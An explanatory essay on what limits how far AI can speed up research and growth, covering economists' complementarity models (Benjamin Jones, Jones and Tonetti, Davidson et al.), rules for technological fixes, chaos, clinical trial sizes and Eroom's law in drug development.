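Nelson's example of an easy test is scurvy. Seafarers learned that citrus juice prevented the disease long before anyone had heard of vitamins, and almost anyone can follow an instruction to drink juice. People can find a remedy through good feedback, but they need some understanding to know which changes will spoil it. In the 1860s the Royal Navy switched from lemons to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and without a theory it had no reason to expect a difference.

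Nelson calls his explanation a conjecture, and the evidence for it is mostly a comparison of fields that differ in many ways. Progress is also possible despite poor feedback. Nelson cites breast cancer as a disease where doctors kept disputing which treatments worked, yet American death rates from it have fallen by more than 40 percent since 1989.

Nelson also suggests that slow fields could change their practice until people can experiment on it. Manufacturers did this when they broke craft work into routines and gave the routines to machines. Tutoring software might do it for some parts of teaching, because a program can give thousands of pupils the same lesson with one detail changed. Nelson doubts that schools could go very far in this direction, since parents and teachers value the differences between children. Even with better software, people would still have to wait a long time to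 see lasting effects.

### Three rules for technological fixes

In 1965 Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix". As Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, explains, Weinberg meant engineering that gets around a problem people usually think of as social, political or cultural. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, joined Nelson in 2008 to ask when this works. Their article in Nature gives three rules, which ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarizes:

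1. The technology must largely embody the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by relatively clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists.

Vaccination meets all three. A vaccine does nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, so it works even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call a "notoriously dysfunctional health care system". Its benefit is hard to dispute, which helps doctors, parents, schools and insurers coordinate. People developed the core more than two centuries ago from folk wisdom and trial and error, and researchers have been improving it ever since.

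Teaching reading meets none of these conditions. A textbook leaves most of the work to the teacher and the class. No method or theory has dominated widely or for long, so researchers have no standard core to improve. Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective, even over a century.

That judgment now looks a little too bleak. Mississippi rose from near the bottom of state rankings in fourth-grade reading in 2013 to the top ten in 2024, after it trained and coached teachers in phonics and began holding back third graders who could not read. But the state made these changes together, so it is hard to know how much each contributed, and other states can't be sure which to copy.

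Sarewitz returned to the subject in *The Vaccine Exception* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), where he warned against treating vaccines as a model for other problems and compared them with masks. The protection a mask gives depends on its material, how people wear it, where they are and how close they stand, and a century of better instruments has hardly reduced the uncertainty about how well masks work. Vaccines and masks were both responses to the same disease, so a lack of money or urgency is unlikely to explain the difference.

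The rules are better for predicting whether a fix will work once someone has it than when someone will find it. An HIV vaccine would fit them about as well as any other vaccine. In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years, but by 2025 there was still none that worked. The technical core existed, but it did not suit a virus that changes so fast and hides inside the immune system.

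The rules also don't guarantee that people will accept a technology. Sarewitz and Nelson observed in 2008 that opposition had not stopped the long-term advance of vaccines. Vaccine technology is still advancing, but in 2025 the United States had more measles cases than in any year for three decades, mostly among people who had not had a vaccine that has worked well since the 1960s. In *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, Pielke gives eyeglasses as an example of a fix that nobody disputes and nuclear power as one that people dispute bitterly. A reactor's output is easy to measure, but the dispute is largely about which risks are acceptable, and a better reactor may or may not settle it.

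### Rules that better evidence would loosen

Some requirements for permission exist because the evidence is poor, so better science can ease them even though they look like human constraints. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work. He writes that the average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, and it takes a huge study to show that such a drug is worth having.

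As a rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about 16/*d*² patients in each group, where *d* is the size of the drug's effect relative to the ordinary variation between patients. Each group needs about 1,600 patients if *d* is 0.1, but only 64 if *d* is 0.5. A drug that is five times as effective therefore needs a trial one twenty-fifth the size, even if the rules for trials stay the same.

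A large benefit does not by itself reveal a drug's rare harms any sooner. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, so ruling out a harm that affects one patient in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients. Better knowledge of how the drug acts might persuade a regulator to worry less about such harms.

Amodei's example of fast approval is the mRNA COVID vaccines, which took nine months, though he thinks they should arguably have taken about two. They were very effective, but the speed had other causes too. Sarewitz points out that the American government also paid for late-stage trials and factories and guaranteed a buyer for the vaccines. The episode shows how fast approval can be when effectiveness, money and political will coincide, but not how much effectiveness would achieve by itself.

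Other rules would stay in place whatever the evidence showed. Nelson remarks that educational experiments would be easier to learn from if schools could require disruptive children to take drugs, or if the state jailed parents whose children skipped school. Most people don't want this, even if they accept that the experiments would improve. It helps to ask a rule's defenders what finding would lead them to relax it. If they can name one, research may move the constraint; otherwise, the dispute is probably about values or interests.

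### Durations that a substitute measurement shortens

Showing that a treatment slows aging might take decades. Amodei suggests that the most important thing missing may be a reliable biomarker of aging, a measurement in the body that would show within months whether the treatment is working. Drug regulators call a measurement that stands in for the real outcome a surrogate endpoint.

He adds that the biomarker must be "non-Goodhart-able", a reference to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A blood marker may track aging well in people who take no drug, but improve in people who take one without lengthening their lives. School exams have the same problem. Nelson quotes a National Research Council finding that pupils may learn new concepts for a test and then go back to their old ideas outside the classroom.

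Showing that a substitute is trustworthy requires comparing it with the real outcome, which is slow to arrive. The best hope of avoiding the wait is to find the comparison in old records, such as frozen blood from people whom doctors then followed for thirty years. AI could search such records very quickly, but they cover only the treatments people took at the time. For an entirely new kind of drug, some doubt about the substitute would remain until the drug's own long-term results came in. A good substitute therefore saves more time on later drugs of a kind than on the first.

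### Chaos, where knowledge helps only slightly

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that simulations predict the weather fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

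Let *e* be the error in today's measurements, *E* the largest error that still leaves a useful forecast, and *D* the time in which an error doubles. The forecast stays useful for

*T* = *D* × log₂(*E*/*e*).

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every day, and today's measurements are about a thousand times more accurate than the forecast needs to be. The forecast then lasts about ten days. Instruments a thousand times better would extend it to twenty days, and every ten days after that would take another thousandfold improvement. Heninger and Johnson note that weather forecasts have improved along a roughly straight line, and they guess that this is because computer power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder. Atoms also have an uncertainty that no instrument can remove, so at some point better measurement stops helping.

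Chaos is therefore as firm an obstacle as any on the list, but it only blocks prediction, and people seldom want a prediction for its own sake. A city that can't know the date of its next flood can still know roughly how often floods come, and build a levee. Heninger and Johnson agree that the long-run statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, though in some systems they too shift unpredictably. A pilot in turbulence doesn't need to predict the air an hour ahead, because the pilot corrects course every few seconds. Chaos is decisive only for plans that depend on a distant detail and allow no correction along the way.

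### Most constraints are mixtures

Real constraints often combine several of the seven kinds. Amodei says that in biology the shortage of data, the slowness of experiments and the complexity of living things are related. Schools are held back by slow data, missing ideas and limits on what parents will accept. The price of rooftop solar panels fell much faster than the cost of permits and installation. It makes little sense to ask whether "education" or "drug development" is movable before separating the constraints within it.

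One kind of constraint can also turn into another. A vaccine trial usually has to wait until enough participants catch the disease naturally, which looks like a fixed duration. Researchers could shorten the wait by deliberately infecting volunteers, so part of the duration depends on consent.

Suppose a vaccine needs two years of design, then a four-year trial, then three years to build a factory, for a total of nine years. If AI cuts the design work to a week, the total falls to about seven. If someone then pays to build the factory during the trial, it falls to about four. This saves more time than the AI did and requires no new knowledge, only a funder who can afford to lose the factory if the vaccine fails. If volunteers then agree to deliberate infection and the trial takes one year, the total falls only to about three, because the factory still takes three years to build.

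## How much one slow step limits the whole: the economists' models

The vaccine's design, trial and factory follow one another, so the total time is the sum of the three. In most research, people work on many tasks at once, and good work on one can sometimes make up for poor work on another. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models the whole range, from tasks that freely replace one another to tasks that all have to go well. The model uses three numbers for any field: the share of research tasks that machines do, how good the machines are at those tasks, and the *complementarity parameter* θ (theta), which sets how far the weakest tasks hold back the rest.

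### Averages that favor the weakest task

The model treats the rate of progress as an average of how much gets done on each task. There are many kinds of average, and θ picks one. For two tasks with outputs *a* and *b*,

average = ((*a*<sup>θ</sup> + *b*<sup>θ</sup>) / 2)<sup>1/θ</sup>.

The formula gives the ordinary arithmetic average when θ is 1 and the harmonic average when θ is −1. It is undefined when θ is exactly 0, but as θ approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric average, the square root of *a* × *b*.

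| θ | Kind of average | Average of 2 and 8 | Average of 2 and 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 5 | 4,000,001 |
| 0 | Geometric | 4 | 4,000 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 3.2 | Just under 4 |
| −∞ | The smaller number | 2 | 2 |

In the last column, a machine has made the stronger task a million times more productive. The arithmetic average rises enormously, but the harmonic average rises only from 3.2 to just under 4. It can't exceed 4 while the weaker task stays at 2, however much the stronger task improves.

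The tasks are complements in this strict sense whenever θ is below zero, and a lower θ means a stronger bottleneck. Economists often instead report the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − θ), so a θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of one half. Amdahl's law is a case of θ = −1, because it takes a harmonic average of the speeds of a computer's parts.

### Better machines, or machines that do more

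In Benjamin Jones's model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and gives each task to people or machines, whichever does more of it per dollar. "Machines" includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. About two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes to people, so Jones usually assigns the remaining third to machines.

Suppose θ is −1, so that progress follows a harmonic average, and machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Progress then becomes 2.25 times as fast, the product of two gains of 1.5. In a laboratory that spends its money well, each group of tasks causes a share of the delay equal to its share of the budget. Machines take a third of the budget, so removing the delay from their tasks makes progress 1/(2/3), or 1.5, times as fast. The laboratory can also move that third of the budget to people, which lets it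 spend 50% more on them and gives another factor of 1.5.

Even this overstates AI's effect, since much of the non-labor third pays for buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does half of the machines' tasks and becomes infinitely good at those, progress speeds up by a factor of just 1.44.

The result changes greatly when machines also take over work that people do now. Let *h* be the share of their present tasks that people keep. With θ at −1 and machines starting from a third of spending, the most that infinitely good machines can do is multiply the rate of progress by

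(2*h*/3)<sup>−2</sup>.

If people keep all their tasks, *h* is 1 and the ceiling is 2.25, as before. The ceiling rises to 4 if they keep three quarters of their tasks, and to 225 if they keep a tenth. The table adds results for machines that are less than infinitely good, using Jones's formula and his assumption that machines start with half of all tasks.

| Share of their tasks that people keep (*h*) | Machines no better than now | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
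|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

Jones concludes that the share of tasks AI takes over matters more than exceptional performance at a few. The table supports this, although two of its cases give the same gain: making machines 100 times better at their present tasks doubles the rate of progress, and so does extending machines of today's quality to 90 percent of human tasks. The first change leaves little room for further gains, because its ceiling is 2.25 times the current rate. The second has a much higher ceiling, and improving the machines would speed up progress further.

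Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold. With these numbers, that requires *h* to fall below about 0.47, however good the machines are. Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such AI would fall short of a tenfold speedup if more than half of what human researchers now do required hands, patients or a particle beam. Jones therefore expects far larger gains in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics.

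A high test score is poor evidence that *h* is low. Most AI benchmarks report an arithmetic average, the percentage of questions the AI gets right. An AI that does nine steps of a project perfectly but can't do the tenth scores 90 percent, yet it can't finish the project unless a person does that step. Jones suggests scoring research benchmarks with the type of average that suits the work. Jones also suggests finding θ by experiment, with researchers varying how well some tasks are done and measuring the effect on the result.

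All these multiples describe growth at the moment the better machines arrive. If each discovery makes the next one harder, the growth rate falls back after its initial jump. Jones thinks the evidence points this way for both computer chips and the economy as a whole. But even a modest speed-up has a large effect if it lasts. A factor of 1.44 would raise productivity growth from 1.8 percent a year to about 2.6 percent. Over 150 years, living standards would multiply nearly fifty times, compared with about fifteen times at the old rate.

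### How low is θ?

The value of −1 comes mainly from a study of teams. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, scored scientists and inventors based on citations and examined how the impact of a joint paper or patent depends on the team members' scores. They found that a team's impact is typically near the harmonic average of those scores, which is closer to the weaker member's score. If θ were 1, a star and a beginner would instead do as well together as two people of middling rank. θ was below zero in all of the hundreds of fields they analyzed separately, with a median of about −1.

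This is good evidence that colleagues are complements, but weaker evidence about machines, because the study varied the people on a team and not their equipment. Benjamin Jones replies that the same principles apply, but a scientist and a computer may not combine the way two scientists do. Scientists also mostly team up with others of similar standing, so mixed teams are unusual. A star who writes with a beginner may be supervising a small training project, in which case the paper's low impact would have little to do with the beginner's weakness.

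Jones also suggests two informal tests. One is whether a mistake in a single task can ruin the whole. When a rubber seal called an O-ring failed on the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the quality of everything else on board made no difference. Where tasks can fail this way, θ is zero or lower.

The other test is whether progress took off when some important task became vastly easier. Jones says that one large statistical calculation, which his computer does in a minute, would take him a lifetime by hand. Economics has not sped up nearly that much, so something else must hold it back. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) applies the test to everyone who uses a computer. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than they had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even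 though the computer can then invert it instantly.

The computing test is less decisive than it sounds because its result depends on how important calculation was to begin with. Suppose θ were 0, which would mean a much weaker bottleneck, and calculation made up 1 percent of the work of economics. Making calculation a billion times faster would then speed up the field by only 23 percent, too little to count as a takeoff. If calculation made up 10 percent of the work, the field would move about eight times faster, and we would surely have noticed.

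Spending on computers is better evidence. When something gets cheaper, buyers use more of it, and whether they spend more or less on it in total depends on how well it can replace other things. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) report that computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Computers took over many new tasks during those years, which by itself should have raised their share. The share fell anyway, which suggests a θ below zero, at least for computers as people used them then.

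None of this fixes θ precisely, and how much precision a forecaster needs depends on *h*. If people keep all their tasks, infinitely good machines speed up progress 3.4 times when θ is −0.5 and 1.8 times when it is −2, so the gain is small either way. If people keep a tenth of their tasks, the same two values of θ limit the speedup to 3,375 times and 58 times.

### Infinite software and 2 percent more income

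Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, study the whole economy instead of one laboratory. They set the elasticity at 0.3 (θ of about −2.3), which implies a stronger bottleneck than Benjamin Jones assumes for research.

They start by asking what would happen if software became infinitely productive. If *s* is the share of national income that goes to the tasks in question, output rises by a factor of

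(1 − *s*)<sup>1/θ</sup>.

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American income. Infinitely good software would therefore raise output by less than 1 percent if θ is −2.3 and by about 2 percent if it is −1. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of national income. Output rises by a little under a fifth if θ is −2.3 and by half if it is −1, and it more than triples if θ is −1/3.

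Two features of the calculation keep these numbers low. First, Jones and Tonetti leave the other tasks unchanged, so people whose work AI takes over don't move to those tasks. At θ = −1, a share of one third gives a factor of 1.5 here but 2.25 in Benjamin Jones's laboratory, because the laboratory shifts the freed effort to its remaining tasks. Second, the calculation covers only what software does now. Infinitely good software would presumably learn to do other things, and most of what optimists hope for from AI would come from those. Jones and Tonetti present the example as a warm-up, and it is best read as an answer to people who think excelling at one kind of task is enough.

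### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti ask how much of past productivity growth came from automation. When a company moves a task from a worker to a machine, the two cost about the same, so the company gains almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. A graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950.

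They estimate that machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, because the tasks still done by people would have held the economy back. So the historical record supports the lesson from the laboratory model that growth comes mainly from extending machines to more tasks.

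The exact percentage is much less reliable. Nobody keeps records of which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took over each one. By its count, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023. If automation went half as fast as this suggests, the machines' advantage over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. If θ is −1, the loss comes to 134 percent, meaning that productivity would have fallen without further automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's contribution at around half. In their March draft, they warn that the numbers may change.

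### Two futures from one model

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and the research improves machines, which then take over more tasks. They run the model with machines everywhere improving either as fast as they have in private business as a whole or as fast as they have in the computer industry, where machines' lead over people grew by 9.5 points a year.

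At the slower speed, growth rises from 2.0 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. At the faster speed, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income is the model's way of showing that nothing in it stops the acceleration. Something outside the model would.)

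These figures change from draft to draft, but not enough to alter the conclusion. In January, Jones and Tonetti put the slower path 19 percent above trend in 2060. In slides from May, Charles Jones puts it about 15 percent above trend, and growth on the faster path reaches 13 percent by 2040.

θ is the same at both speeds, so the gap between the two futures comes from how quickly machines improve and take over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti give a rough condition for runaway growth when people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it. Let *x* be the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With their other numbers, growth eventually runs away if 0.5 + 1.43*x* is greater than 3, so the dividing line is an *x* of about 1.75. They put *x* at 1.7 for private business and at about 4 for computers. Private business is so near the line that a small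 error in ChatGPT's task list could put it on the other side, though the runaway would still be many decades off.

They also vary the very long run. In one version machines eventually do everything, in another people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, and in a third people's share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. At the slower speed, these three futures are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. At that speed, the common argument over whether some work will always need people makes no difference to a forecast for this century.

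### Baumol's cost disease

If people do keep 3 percent of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. This is an extreme case of Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. A simple example is an economy that produces only shirts and haircuts, with half its workers in each trade. Output per worker rises 4 percent a year for shirts and not at all for haircuts. Barbers' wages still have to keep up with factory wages, or nobody would cut hair, so haircuts get steadily more expensive compared with shirts. If people go on wanting one haircut for every shirt, workers have to move from factories to barbershops. The economy grows 2 percent a year at first. After about 35 years, each factory worker makes four times as many shirts, only a fifth of workers are still in the factories, and growth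 is down to 0.8 percent. If shirt productivity rose faster, haircuts would limit growth sooner.

Benjamin Jones takes this to mean that bottlenecks apply twice, because slow tasks limit progress in each field of research and slow fields then limit the economy. Health has the same structure, since a person cured of cancer can still die of heart disease. In *Bottlenecks, Sectoral Imbalances, and the US Productivity Slowdown*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson propose that slow fields have already held back the US economy once. American productivity growth has been disappointing since the 1970s despite rapid innovation in computing and electronics, partly, they suggest, because innovation was so concentrated. An industry also needs its suppliers to improve, and many suppliers did not improve enough.

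### The speed of automation is an assumption

The user has to supply *h* in Benjamin Jones's formula, and Jones and Tonetti take the speed of automation from the past. Optimists and skeptics disagree about which tasks will stay slow and for how long, so neither model can settle their dispute.

Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Charles Jones speak in 2026, finds much of the talk sensible but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario. Jones and Tonetti think people will go on rewiring renovated buildings and running kindergarten classrooms for at least several decades. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around 2030, and thinks Jones's own model would give much the same growth as the blogger predicts if it used that date. If so, they disagree mainly about how soon robots will match human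 workers rather than about economics.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes Jones and Tonetti's simulation for assuming that a new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In real life, whoever speeds up the slowest task stands to earn the most, so inventors should concentrate on it. Coey also points out that the model has no digital workers. Its human labor grows only as fast as the population, while a company that can run AI as a worker can add workers by buying chips.

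Jones and Tonetti have a fair reply to the point about incentives, which is that companies had just as much reason to automate slow, expensive tasks in 1970. Their method assumes that companies tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first. Even so, machines took over only about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Charles Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 robot race across the desert, despite plenty of money and interest. The reply is weaker against digital workers, because the historical rate depended on the supply of human effort, which AI could multiply.

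The share of work left to people, *h*, may fall and then partly recover, because new tools can create new work for people. In a discussion of Benjamin Jones's paper, Bronwyn Hall looks at particle physics, where computers transformed key tasks but people's share of the important ones has remained high. The share may also fall suddenly. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) quotes a paper by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which workers freed from one task concentrate on the others and do them better. A company may then do best to automate several linked tasks together or none of them. Automation would come in jumps even if AI improved smoothly, and slow automation so far would be a poor guide to the next few years.

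### From small changes to enormous ones

Economists estimate θ from modest variation, such as teams with somewhat better or worse members, or wages that drift over decades. They then apply it to machines that become a thousand times better, though the same value may not hold for changes that large.

*Comment on Barnett 2025* examines Barnett's estimate of what would happen if the remote workforce grew a thousandfold. The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work. With an elasticity of 10 (θ = 0.9), output rises by a factor of 300. With an elasticity of 0.5 (θ = −1), it rises by a factor of between 1.5 and 3. The comment argues that a formula fitted to small historical changes can't be relied on for a change this large, and that remote work might replace other work easily at first and then hardly at all. Suppose half of a hospital's in-person consultations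 could just as well take place by video. An administrator who moved a few of them online would wrongly conclude that remote and in-person work are nearly interchangeable throughout the hospital, even in surgery.

That argument can support skepticism about explosive growth or weaken it. Given time, people reorganize their work around whatever becomes abundant. Jones and Tonetti note that machines replace labor more easily once companies can change which tasks they automate, so a θ measured with the tasks held fixed understates how easily machines will replace labor later. Coey doubts that the numbers describing how ideas lead to further ideas will stay the same when AI can search and combine everything scientists have written. A forecaster who relies on θ for a thousandfold change should use a wide range of values on both sides of the historical estimate.

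### Automation that outruns the bottleneck

The laboratory in Benjamin Jones's model has a fixed budget and gets no help from progress elsewhere. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research in one sector as making research in others more productive. Better chips help people who write software, and better software helps people who design chips. Higher output also funds more research. Both feedback loops are weakened as ideas become harder to find.

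Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than that tendency. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in technology leads to a further 9 percent, which leads to 8.1 percent, and so on. The improvements shrink toward zero and add up to about 100 percent. If help from other sectors raises the 9 to 11, each round is bigger than the last. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the same threshold in terms of money: every dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

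In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, leads to infinite growth within six years. Jones and Tonetti get a very different result, but their model has no separate research sector for AI. Davidson and colleagues also make a much stronger assumption, that AI fully automates a sector. This sets that sector's *h* to zero, which removes the ceiling in Benjamin Jones's formula.

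Davidson and colleagues considered bottlenecks and found that they don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. Jones's formula shows why speed matters. With θ at −1, the ceiling on the rate of progress quadruples each time *h* halves. If *h* halves every year, progress can keep accelerating without a pause, even though some human task is always the bottleneck. But if *h* gets stuck at a tenth, because the last tasks need patients who take five years to show a result, the rate of progress can't exceed 225 times its old level.

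## Drug development: better tools without cheaper drugs

Many tasks in drug development have to wait for patients. Researchers got much better at most of the others, yet the cost of developing a new drug rose about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley (2016) list some of the improvements in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. New methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Calculating a protein's structure from X-ray data now takes less than a thousandth of the working hours it took 50 years earlier. Testing a library of compounds against a protein has become ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing is over a billion times faster than it was in the 1970s.

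### Eroom's law and what it measures

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three co-authors named this trend *Eroom's law*. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. From 1950 to about 2010, each billion dollars that the industry spent on research, adjusted for inflation, led to fewer and fewer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved. The number halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold fall in total.

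Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010 and has approved roughly twice as many since. Spending grew much faster than approvals until 2010, and since then the two have grown at similar rates. Scannell told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* in 2026 that drugs per billion dollars had "bumped around flat" since 2010.

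The decline stopped too early for today's AI to be the reason. Scannell credits modern genetics, which lets researchers match a drug to a group of patients who share a simple genetic fault. These groups are often small, so the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients, and counting approvals overstates the recovery.

A count of approvals also leaves out how much good each drug does. The first COVID vaccine and a cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life each count as one. Companies also have to provide far more evidence that a drug works than they did in 1960, so some of the extra money has paid for better knowledge of the drugs, which the measure doesn't capture.

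Prices and profits are missing too. Drug companies earned unusually high returns on research from at least the 1960s until about 2000, even though each billion dollars produced fewer and fewer drugs, because profits grew along with costs. In the early 1960s the American industry's profits were about twice its research spending, but research spending now exceeds profits. Scannell thinks recent returns have probably been lower than investors could expect elsewhere, though the new weight-loss drugs may have raised them slightly. If returns stay that low, companies may develop fewer drugs even as the science improves.

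### Four causes, and what knowledge could do about them

Scannell and his co-authors proposed four causes in the 2012 paper. In 2026, Scannell still considered them broadly right for the years up to 2010.

They called the first the "better than the Beatles" problem. New songs would struggle if everyone could play the Beatles for free and never got tired of them. Similarly, a new drug for high blood pressure has to beat excellent old ones that have lost their patents and often sell for a tenth of their former price. Such generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90 percent. More knowledge can't remove this constraint, because every success adds another drug that later ones have to beat. But the constraint applies only where good treatments exist, so it pushes companies toward diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where nothing works well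 and missing knowledge is a much bigger part of the problem.

The second cause is the cautious regulator. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the United States tightened its rules in 1962, and later scandals led to further rules that regulators have rarely relaxed. Scannell would now rename this cause, because he thinks regulators reflect what society expects of them. Most people would not want doctors to experiment on patients as freely as they did in 1950. Knowledge could ease part of this constraint. A laboratory test that reliably predicted liver damage might justify smaller safety trials, but it would not change how much risk people will accept.

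The third is a habit of throwing money at problems. Companies added staff and projects because research paid well and large budgets brought prestige. A lack of knowledge did not cause this habit, and Scannell thinks falling returns have probably weakened it since 2012. AI could revive it through a likely rush of investment, which Scannell compares to American cancer research, where high prices have drawn in so much money that many companies chase the same few targets.

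The fourth cause is that companies overestimated how much molecular biology and brute-force screening would improve a drug's chances in people. Knowledge has a better chance of removing this cause than the others, but it has to be knowledge of which laboratory results hold up in patients.

The list leaves out the popular explanation that researchers have already found the easy drugs. Scannell and Bosley object that the explanation is often circular, because the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that companies spend more to find them.

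### Why a slightly better test can beat a hundredfold increase in testing

Scannell and Bosley describe drug discovery as a series of decisions. A company starts with many candidates, of which only a few would work, and uses a test at each step to decide which to keep. Suppose it starts with 1,000 bad candidates for every good one, and each of three tests passes half the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones. Each test improves the odds tenfold, so good and bad candidates are equally common after the third. If each test passes 10 percent of the bad ones instead, eight bad candidates remain for every good one.

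The tests use stand-ins for patients, such as mice, cells in a dish or computer simulations. *Predictive validity* is how well a test's ranking of candidate drugs matches the ranking that trials in patients would give. Scannell and Bosley measure it as a correlation, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

Small differences in validity matter a lot. Suppose a laboratory tests many candidates and picks the one with the best score. If scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, and both are measured in standard deviations above the average, the winner's expected quality is its score multiplied by the correlation between score and quality.

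The best of 1,000 candidates typically scores about 3.2, and the best of 100,000 about 4.4. Testing a hundred times as many candidates therefore raises the winning score by only about 35 percent, because extreme scores are rare. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the winner's expected quality by 50 percent. The table gives the chance that the winner is among the best 1 percent of all candidates.

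| Correlation with results in patients | Best of 1,000 candidates | Best of 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 13% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 44% |

A laboratory with a correlation of 0.2 gains slightly more from raising it to 0.3 than from testing a hundred times as many candidates. At 0.3, raising the correlation by another 0.1 helps about as much as the extra testing. At 0.4, the extra testing helps more, unless the laboratory already tests 100,000 candidates. In that case, testing a hundred times as many raises its chance from 27 to about 41 percent, while a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 44 percent.

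Scannell and Bosley's own calculations gave similar results. Over much of the range they examined, a gain of 0.1 does more than a tenfold increase in testing, and it can sometimes offset a hundredfold increase. They suspect most people in the industry would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as noise, if they could measure it at all.

More tests don't easily make up for poor ones. In one of their examples, a tenth of all candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test with a correlation of 0.9, a company screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it screens 33, and with three at 0.6 it screens 70. The single test also lets fewer bad candidates through.

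### How the best models put themselves out of work

The calculation shows that a small fall in predictive validity could have canceled out enormous gains in laboratory efficiency, but not that validity actually fell. Nobody has measured validity precisely, because that would mean giving a large number of drugs, including bad ones, to both mice and people.

The evidence that average validity fell is mostly historical. In the decades after 1940, researchers tested few compounds, but often directly in patients or in animals with a very similar illness. Results in animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure predicted well what would work in people. These models led to effective drugs that eventually became cheap generics, so companies had little reason to keep using the models. The diseases that still lacked effective drugs were mostly those with poor models. Scannell and Bosley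 present this account as a hypothesis. It would explain how average validity could fall without any single model getting worse.

If they are right, whether AI can make drugs cheaper depends on how people use it. Scannell warns that training AI on data from poor models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is more hopeful about companies that start from human data or realistic biology and then use AI to test more candidates. That combination is in the bottom right corner of the table, where the chance of success is highest.

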